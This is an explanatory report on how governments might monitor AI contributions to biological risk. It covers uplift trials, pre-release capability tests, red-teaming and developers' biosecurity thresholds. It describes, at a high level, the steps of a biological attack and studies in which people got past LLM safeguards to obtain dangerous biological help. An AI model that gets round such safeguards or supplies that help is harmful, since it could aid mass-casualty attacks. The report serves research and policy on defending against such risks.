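# Government monitoring of dangerous AI capabilities and the scope of biosecurity rules

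## How could AI add to biological risk, and what can a government monitor?

Biological risk is the chance that a pathogen or toxin will do serious harm to people, animals or crops. Such harm can begin in nature, in a laboratory accident or in a deliberate attack, all without AI. In the past few years, however, AI systems have become useful to biologists. They predict the shapes of proteins, propose new proteins, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. Governments therefore have to ask whether these systems could also help someone malicious or careless, and how officials would find out.

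The first difficulty is that AI models for biology can be dual-use, meaning that they serve good ends but could also do damage. *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, a page from the World Health Organization's Africa office, uses the term to cover inadvertent harm as well as malice. A model that predicts which mutations will let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine makers prepare for the next variant, but an attacker could want the same prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes a chemistry case in which researchers made trivial changes to a model designed to make molecules less toxic and got it to make them more toxic. Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous part of a biological model, because scientists want the same ability to understand and redesign biology.

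### Two kinds of model

Large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of human text, including scientific papers, and can write answers, plans and computer code. Frontier LLMs, the most capable at a given time, cost so much to train that only a small number of companies build them. Many of those companies keep their models on their own servers and give users access through a website or a paid connection, but some publish the models themselves.

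Developers train a biological AI model on DNA, protein sequences or molecular structures, and it returns a predicted structure, a score for a mutation or a new sequence. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures. ESM3 designs proteins, and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, generates DNA at the scale of whole genomes. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, including a few frontier LLMs, and finds that universities built the great majority. Companies were much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI judged most notable. About one model in five was adapted from an existing one.

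The two kinds of model also differ in how developers can handle harmful requests. Companies train LLMs to refuse them. Protein and genome models mostly take sequences and structures as input, without a statement of the user's purpose, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that refusal training carries over poorly to them. Protection has to come mostly from outside these models, above all from control over who can use them.

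That control depends on the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A developer can monitor users, cut off suspicious accounts and check outputs only while it runs the model, so it loses these controls when others run their own copies. Estimates of how common open weights are in biology differ. The *International AI Safety Report* describes most biological AI models as open-weight. Epoch AI found published weights for only 23% of the models in its database, but 58% came with the code to run the model and 46% with the training data, which a competent group could sometimes use to train its own copy. Just 3.8% were available only through a connection that the developer controls.

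Training compute also comes up throughout the policy debate. It is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The figures Epoch AI could find for biology models ran from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, a ten-million-fold range, and the largest biology training runs still used only about a hundredth as much compute as those of frontier AI.

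### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Much of the debate still relies on a distinction from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). The paper argues that LLMs mainly enable more people to cause harm, while biological AI models mainly make the worst possible harm more severe.

The argument that AI could widen access to biological weapons is partly historical. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make them and failed. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but still ran into problems that Sandbrink suggests an AI laboratory assistant might have helped solve. An LLM can draw on many sources at once, tailor explanations to what the user already knows and help with planning. The Soviet and Iraqi state programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, so an AI system that could do a team's scientific work would remove an unintended obstacle.

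The argument about the ceiling concerns people who are already skilled. Some biologists suspect that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how badly they harm their hosts, and Sandbrink worries that design models could eventually overcome this trade-off. More predictable weapons might also appeal to states that had little use for the older kind. The United States, for example, never put its 1960s biological weapons into its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. A redesigned sequence may also no longer resemble anything on the lists used by export controls and DNA sellers. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and left open how much better an LLM is than a search engine at teaching dangerous material.

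The neat division rested on an assumption about users, namely that amateurs could not work a biological AI model. NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, made it explicit. It sorted risk by the type of tool and by the user's skill and intent, and it listed no current concern where an amateur met a biological AI model, since the amateur would lack both the biology and the computing. (The same paper held that LLMs did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, a verdict on the systems of 2023.)

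LLM agents have weakened that assumption. An agent is an LLM inside software that lets it plan, run other programs and act on the results. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, found that agents could choose suitable biological software and begin to operate it, with mixed reliability. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for protein design in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. The best agents handled the software well but were much weaker at devising a strategy.

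A single agent can therefore both widen access and raise the ceiling, the two dangers Sandbrink distinguished. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, an agent may let a beginner use a biological AI model without the expertise it normally requires, and may help an expert chain several such models into a more ambitious design project. The brief also warns that an agent might use published papers and open code to rebuild a function that a developer had chosen to withhold. Sandbrink had expected LLMs and biological AI models to converge. This makes regulation harder, because a test of either one alone can miss what the two can do together. Wider access and a higher ceiling remain different dangers, but officials can no longer tell from the type of model which one to expect.

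### From intention to release

No AI model causes an outbreak by itself. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the general steps between an idea and actual harm, which policy writers often call the biorisk chain. It traces them once for an attacker and once for a legitimate laboratory that has an accident. The table simplifies these steps and adds where AI might contribute.

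| Step | Deliberate misuse | Accident in legitimate research | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone decides to seek a biological weapon | A scientist forms a hypothesis | An LLM can suggest ideas or make a project look achievable |
| Planning | The attacker gathers scientific and practical information | The laboratory writes a research plan and assesses its safety | An LLM can find, explain and combine information |
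| Design (optional) | The attacker tries to make an agent more harmful or harder to detect | The laboratory alters an agent to study it or to develop a treatment | A biological AI model can predict or propose changes; an LLM agent may operate it |
| Materials | The attacker obtains equipment and biological material | The laboratory orders from its usual suppliers | An LLM can advise on supplies; AI-redesigned sequences may be harder for DNA sellers to recognise |
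| Laboratory work | The attacker produces the agent and prepares it for use | Staff carry out experiments | An LLM can help to troubleshoot; automated laboratories can take over some tasks |
| Release and spread | The attacker deploys the agent | Containment fails | Mostly indirect, through earlier planning and design |

Real projects often repeat earlier steps, so the order is only a guide. The most important boundary is between design and materials, where a plan has to become a physical thing. Most of the help AI offers comes before that boundary. Uplift means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Chan and colleagues likewise read the evidence so far as showing uplift mainly in digital work and much less at the laboratory bench.

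Which AI models deserve attention depends partly on whether an attacker needs the design step. An attacker who settles for a known pathogen can skip it, so a biological AI model may add little, though an LLM could still help with planning and troubleshooting. The biological AI model becomes central if the attacker wants a pathogen worse than those found in nature, which has to be designed. However, AI-generated designs often fail, and someone has to test them physically. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and researchers had confirmed it in the laboratory.

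Accidents follow the same chain, but without hostile intent. Biosafety means protection against accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity means protection against deliberate misuse. The NSCEB paper describes how an inaccurate or biased AI output could lead a well-meaning user to create something more harmful than intended, though it rated this possibility as small for experts using biological AI models. An LLM's confident advice might also persuade a novice to attempt work beyond their competence. Checking customers' identities and motives does little to prevent such accidents, because these customers are honest. Reviewing the safety of the experiment would do more, but in the United States most such review is a condition of federal research funding, and Batalis notes that privately funded work largely escapes it.

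### Where a government can look

The idea that governments should monitor AI systematically predates the current alarm about biology. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that states build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They compared this to tracking inflation, which governments need to do to manage an economy. They used "measurement" to mean reducing uncertainty about something at one moment, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement to show changes. They wanted governments to do much of this work themselves, partly to train officials who understand the technology and partly because they expected companies to otherwise fill the gap with measures that suited commercial interests.

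They proposed that officials test products that any customer could buy, without special access to companies. Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, on the ground that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Biological risk gives some support to this demand, because a test that begins on the day an open-weight model is released may accurately reveal a danger when it is too late to withdraw the model.

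A government can monitor AI training, testing before release, use after release, and the spread of models and data.

At the training stage, officials can ask who is building a model, how much compute they are using and what data they are training it on. Compute is a natural thing to monitor for frontier LLMs because they need very large computing facilities. Data may be a more informative signal for biological AI models. Epoch AI judges that data supply and quality limit progress on these models more than compute does. Its database includes 38 models whose developers used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

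Pre-release tests measure what the finished model can do. Developers of frontier LLMs now routinely report such tests for biological dangers. But only 2.5% of models in Epoch AI's whole database had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier LLMs.

Once a model is in use, a government can monitor it through records of what people ask it, what software it operates and what goes wrong. The company that runs the model holds those records, but it has none for copies that users download and run on their own machines. In that case, a government can only track which models and datasets are public, who has adapted them, and how capable the adaptations are. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* attempts this kind of tracking. It builds on an earlier index that examined 57 leading biological AI models and marked 13 "Red", its label for high concern. Eight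 of those 13 were fully open source.

A government must also decide which AI models to monitor, a choice known as regulatory scope. Rules for a handful of large LLMs are comparatively easy to run because the developers are few, rich and already testing their models. But GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that policies designed around chatbots may do little about biological AI models, for which training compute may be a poor guide to danger. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and expressed more concern about open biological tools and data, some of them from universities, than about those that drug companies keep private. Rules that covered all scientific AI would include those open tools, but they would also apply to many university groups whose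 models pose little danger and who have no compliance department.

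## How strong is the evidence that AI raises biological risk?

How much regulation the risk can justify depends on how much AI helps and whom it helps. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which researchers give one group an LLM and the internet, give another group only the internet, and set both the same task. The internet-only group is essential because plenty of dangerous information was public long before chatbots existed. In a 2023 exercise, students with no scientific training used LLMs to plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that nobody checked what the students could have found with a search engine.

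Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every study uses a stand-in: a written plan, exam questions or a harmless laboratory task. The results depend heavily on which one the researchers choose.

### Planning an attack on paper

In the best-known early study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack and randomly chose which teams could use an LLM as well as the internet. Peppin and colleagues count 45 participants, with varying knowledge of biology and of LLMs. The LLM teams' plans were not significantly more workable (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear 64% of the time even if the LLM made no difference). The models dated from summer 2023, and with so few teams the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI then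 tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, and also found no significant uplift.

Amazon has since run a much larger version. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biology participants had typically taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Forty-nine of them used an unreleased frontier model from the start, 45 had only a search engine, and another 45 wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

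The researchers decided in advance that "material uplift" meant a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological weapons met this standard. That makes the negative result for biology more believable, because it shows that the method can detect uplift. Still, the standard is high, and a smaller improvement in biology would not have counted. The model gave expert-level instruction in 19% of the biology cases, but the plans' chance of success fell below the researchers' threshold.

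Non-experts may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, since that person can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates, and those who used its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The graders still judged none of their plans fully workable.

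### Solving problems at a computer

Novices gain a great deal from LLMs on questions with known answers, which are easier to mark than attack plans because a plan's score is partly a matter of opinion. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely at a computer, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Ten novices without a scientific background alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds but little experience of complex biology, mostly did one long task each, either with or without LLMs. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025.

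The LLMs raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times the original and still a large effect.

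On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. LLMs alone often did better than novices using them, so many participants were not using the models as well as they could have.

Novices with LLM access did no better than those without it on one long virology task, scoring 53% against 58%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the LLM's advantage. If they are right, LLMs help partly by finding the right source, which a determined person could sometimes do without an LLM.

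Uplift also depends on whether users can get past a model's safeguards. In the same study, about 90% of the participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty in doing so. In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to make 14 LLMs give dangerous biological help and found widespread weaknesses in their safeguards. They did not compare people with and without an LLM, so the study does not measure uplift. The paper is also inconsistent about whether any of the models' designs were physically made. The abstract describes some as physically realised, but according to the introduction, the team did not carry out the synthesis, for safety reasons.

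### Working in a laboratory

Two groups have tested whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory work. The participants were asked to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and the other five could use only the internet.

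Three of the ChatGPT users and one of the internet group finished at the first attempt. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three of the internet group had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. A difference of one person means very little. Experts also helped volunteers who were stuck, and the task was easy enough that most of the internet group completed it. The researchers called the study a pilot, and it is mainly useful for what they learned about running one.

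The nonprofit Active Site ran a far bigger experiment between June and August 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to an LLM group or an internet-only group, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

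Only 4 of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether LLMs helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

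The LLM group appeared to make more partial progress. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main comparison. The upper limit is perhaps more useful than the estimate itself, since it suggests that a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

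In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to identify another explanation for the weak result besides the obvious one, that novices lacked practical skill. Before starting the DNA task at the bench, participants had to choose their materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the LLM group with requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several options, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

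Bad advice from the models may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than it first appeared, and the practical work a smaller one. The 41% is an upper estimate, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

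### Why the results differ, and why they age

The computer study and the Active Site trial used models of about the same age, so better models cannot explain why LLMs helped so much in one and so little in the other. Part of the reason is that experts write the questions in a biology test, using the right terms and including the relevant facts, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. A mistake early in an experiment can also ruin everything after it, whereas someone who gets one exam question wrong can still score well on the rest.

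Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or tell whether cells look healthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

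Relying on tacit knowledge for protection would be a mistake, however. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. One result from the Active Site trial supports them. The researchers expected beginners to struggle with cell culture because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without an LLM managed it.

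Automation could weaken the barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the machines that carry it out. People still built the laboratory, prepared the materials and dealt with equipment failures. Turner notes that the published demonstrations covered only work on DNA and similar molecules, without living cells or animals, and did not measure how much a novice could do.

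For these reasons, a trial's results quickly go out of date. The Active Site team published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and no comparable trial has tested the models now on sale. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a randomised trial every six months, and names skilled staff, more than money, as the main constraint. It also calls for trials with experts, which will be harder to design. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a cheaper compromise, in which researchers would run an occasional large trial to find out exactly where AI helps people, then write tests for those points and repeat them on every new model.

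Without fresh trials, officials would have to rely on expert judgement, which has a poor record here. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result. The median guess was that 27% of the LLM group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, guessed 16%.

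### What biological AI models can design

The main evidence on biological AI models concerns what skilled users can design with them, and it provides little information about uplift.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing AI models could help design relatively simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It cited a shortage of suitable data as a major reason.

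Six months later, however, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025) that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these grew better than the natural virus used as the template. Evo's developers had deliberately trained the models without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

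The experiment shows that AI can design a whole working viral genome, but that is a long way from designing a human pathogen. The template virus has one of the smallest and best-studied genomes in biology, about 5,400 DNA letters long. The team could test hundreds of designs quickly and safely in bacteria, and about 95% of them failed. Nobody could test designs for a human virus on people in that way. The researchers were also experts, so the result is relevant to the worst harm that skilled people might cause, but hardly at all to what a beginner could do.

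According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, LLM agents now let those experts try out far more designs than before, which matters when most designs fail. As of September 2026, however, Chan and colleagues knew of no confirmed human pathogen made this way.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Peppin and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case at the end of 2024. They observed that studies with a proper comparison group had found no statistically significant uplift from LLMs. They argued that even a real gain in information would affect only an early part of the biorisk chain, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later steps. They thought biological AI models were too unreliable to be much of a danger yet. Even the structures predicted by AlphaFold, a great success in the field, had worked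 less well in drug-design software than structures measured by experiment. They did not dismiss the risk, and wanted researchers to study the whole chain and pay more attention to models built for biology than to all general-purpose AI models.

Later evidence has weakened parts of this argument. Findings of "no significant uplift" from small studies were always weak evidence, and LLMs have since given novices a large advantage on computer tasks. The bacteriophage experiment shows that biological AI models can sometimes produce designs that work. The point about the rest of the chain has held up much better, and the Active Site result is consistent with it.

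The usual reply is that AI may help at several steps, and that small gains multiply. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | AI helps only with planning | AI helps with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a workable plan | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Getting the materials | 40% | 40% | 50% |
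| Doing the laboratory work | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Releasing the agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Whole attack** | **1%** | **1.4%** | **2.6%** |

In the last column, AI multiplies the chance of success at each of three steps by 1.5 or less, yet the overall chance rises 2.6-fold. A study of any one step might therefore find no significant effect even if the overall increase is serious. The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics. If AI helped only with planning, even a perfect plan would at most double the overall chance, to 2%. For someone who cannot do the laboratory work, the overall chance stays at zero however good the plan is.

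How much AI raises the risk depends on whether it helps at several steps, above all the hardest one. The Active Site trial offers a rough check. If LLMs made success at each of the three core tasks 1.4 times as likely, and these gains multiplied, people with LLMs should have been nearly three times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues estimated that they were only about 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. There was therefore no sign in the laboratory that the gains from mid-2025 models multiplied. The trial did not cover planning an attack, finding materials or setting up a laboratory, where AI might also help.

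Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, meaning an accident or attack that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterward. It was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded.

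These are guesses from a group that had just misjudged the trial, but they give a sense of what is at stake for regulators. Raising the chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 400 expected deaths a year, and the worst outbreaks would kill far more.

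## How are dangerous biological capabilities tested before release?

A trial like Active Site's takes months, but a company about to release a model usually wants an answer within weeks. Most pre-release tests are therefore quicker and cheaper, and someone has to judge what their results mean for the actual risk. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Some also give outside testers early access to their models. These testers include SecureBio, a US nonprofit, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

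### From a harm to a safe test

Testers have to start by deciding which harms to look for, because nobody can test for every way a model might contribute to an accident or attack. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a 2025 commentary on US policy, recommends that CAISI first rank the possible outcomes, with pandemics at the top. It should then identify the capabilities of concern that could contribute to those outcomes, and only then build tests for those capabilities. Hopkins warns that dozens of expensive tests would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser risks.

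In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the safety policies of three leading AI companies and found that their biological thresholds mostly concern mass casualties. California law, however, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A test designed around pandemics could miss a model that makes an attack on that smaller scale much easier.

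Testers next need to work out which steps of the biorisk chain a model might help with. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of design, according to Anterola and colleagues, and there are no agreed tests for some of the later practical steps. Some steps can also be completed in several ways, so a test that covers only one can understate the danger. If an attacker had two independent ways to complete a step, with a 20% and a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%.

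Like the researchers who run uplift studies, testers rely on proxy tests, which use safe tasks that need skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model. In a computer simulation, the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which few attackers would have. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

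### What each kind of test can show

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating a safety test like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims the results support. The answers differ a good deal between the main kinds of test.

Expert question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Experts score about 22% on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Testers can track trends by repeating such a test on every new model. A high score does not show that a beginner could use the answers.

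Models may also have seen the answers during training. To avoid this, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model could not have memorised these results, but 21 is a small sample.

Longer written tasks are closer to real work but harder to mark. For its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had models write complete laboratory protocols and used other AI models to mark them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked something essential. Because an AI marker might reward an answer that merely sounds expert, the institute then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory.

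Agent tasks test whether a model can do the work, not only describe it. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports on ABC-Bench, a set of these tasks. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled the intended DNA in all three attempts. SecureBio cautions that the tasks cover only a narrow part of what an attacker would need. The testers also gave the agent a clear goal and suitable tools, which a real user would have to supply.

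In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and follow up on whatever looks promising. They can find problems that no question writer anticipated. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and had them look for sensitive or new ideas using short, open-ended prompts. The experts judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. This is mildly reassuring, but a persistent expert might get further than two people deliberately imitating a novice. OpenAI also kept the details secret for safety, so outsiders cannot check the experts' judgment.

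Red-teaming can show that a model can give dangerous help, but it usually has no comparison group and so cannot measure uplift. Only uplift trials can measure it, so they carry more weight than the other tests despite their cost.

### Why biological AI models need different tests

An LLM red team mostly looks for dangerous knowledge that some experts already have. GovAI points out that a red team working on a biological AI model might have to create new dangerous knowledge, such as the design of a virus that does not yet exist. Someone might then have to make the virus to find out whether the design worked, which could make the test more dangerous than the model.

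GovAI proposes instead that governments list the most worrying capabilities and search published research for signs that existing models have them. This creates no new hazard, but GovAI would still keep the findings private because a list of the most dangerous models would also help attackers. However, the search can find only capabilities that someone has already noticed and published.

Direct testing may still make sense for a few biological AI models. Hopkins wants CAISI to offer developers this testing, and to choose models based on their training data, generality and ability to work easily with other AI systems, as well as their size.

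### Setting a baseline and finding the best performance

A score of 60% means little without a comparison. Testers can compare the model with experts to see how capable it is, or run an uplift trial to see how much it improves people's performance. Expert baselines can mislead. People with doctorates scored only 38% on UK AISI's private biology questions because the questions were difficult and covered many specialities, so a model that beats them may not be able to do any one expert's job.

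Testers also ask for versions without safeguards so they can measure the most a model can do, since a determined user may eventually manage the same. SecureBio received one version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, another without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, and others with the full protection planned for the public. SecureBio left refused questions out of its knowledge scores, so the 61% describes what the model knows. A member of the public would get much less help with dangerous questions.

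An agent's score also depends on the software and computing power that testers give it. UK AISI raised one model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving the software around it. In 2026, AISI reported that agents' measured abilities change when testers raise the usual limits on computing power. A model may therefore score low only because the testers did not try hard enough.

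### How developers set their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Anterola and colleagues compared the biological thresholds that three companies had published by July 2026. The table paraphrases those thresholds.

| Company and date of policy | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model significantly helps attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
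| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis work without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None published |

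OpenAI's lower threshold concerns only the creation of a threat, whereas Anthropic's also covers its use and requires the potential for catastrophe. If the thresholds are read literally, a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Anthropic's. OpenAI also names a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a company can't argue that its model adds nothing because competitors' models already give the same help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so whether a model crosses it could depend on how many people can use the model as well as on what it can do.

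The upper thresholds have less in common. Anthropic's depends on the scale of the damage, while OpenAI's depends on whether the threat is new or the model can work alone.

All this wording leaves much to the developer's judgment. Anthropic's policy used to name in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. It now calls for a compelling argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it was hard to be confident whether the model crossed even the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave the "significant help" described in the upper threshold, if those words were read literally. The company nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal reading did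 not match the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

Companies have also used this freedom to be cautious. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 without definitive evidence that it qualified, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 at its own lower threshold. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models High in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

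Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. In Anthropic's uplift trials, Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores 1.97-fold, just short of the company's preset level of 2. The groups were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the gap means very little.

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find a common minimum threshold for all three companies. They started from a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success. For cyberattacks, they could compare their estimates with recorded incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check these numbers, and the researchers concluded that they could not yet defend a specific threshold.

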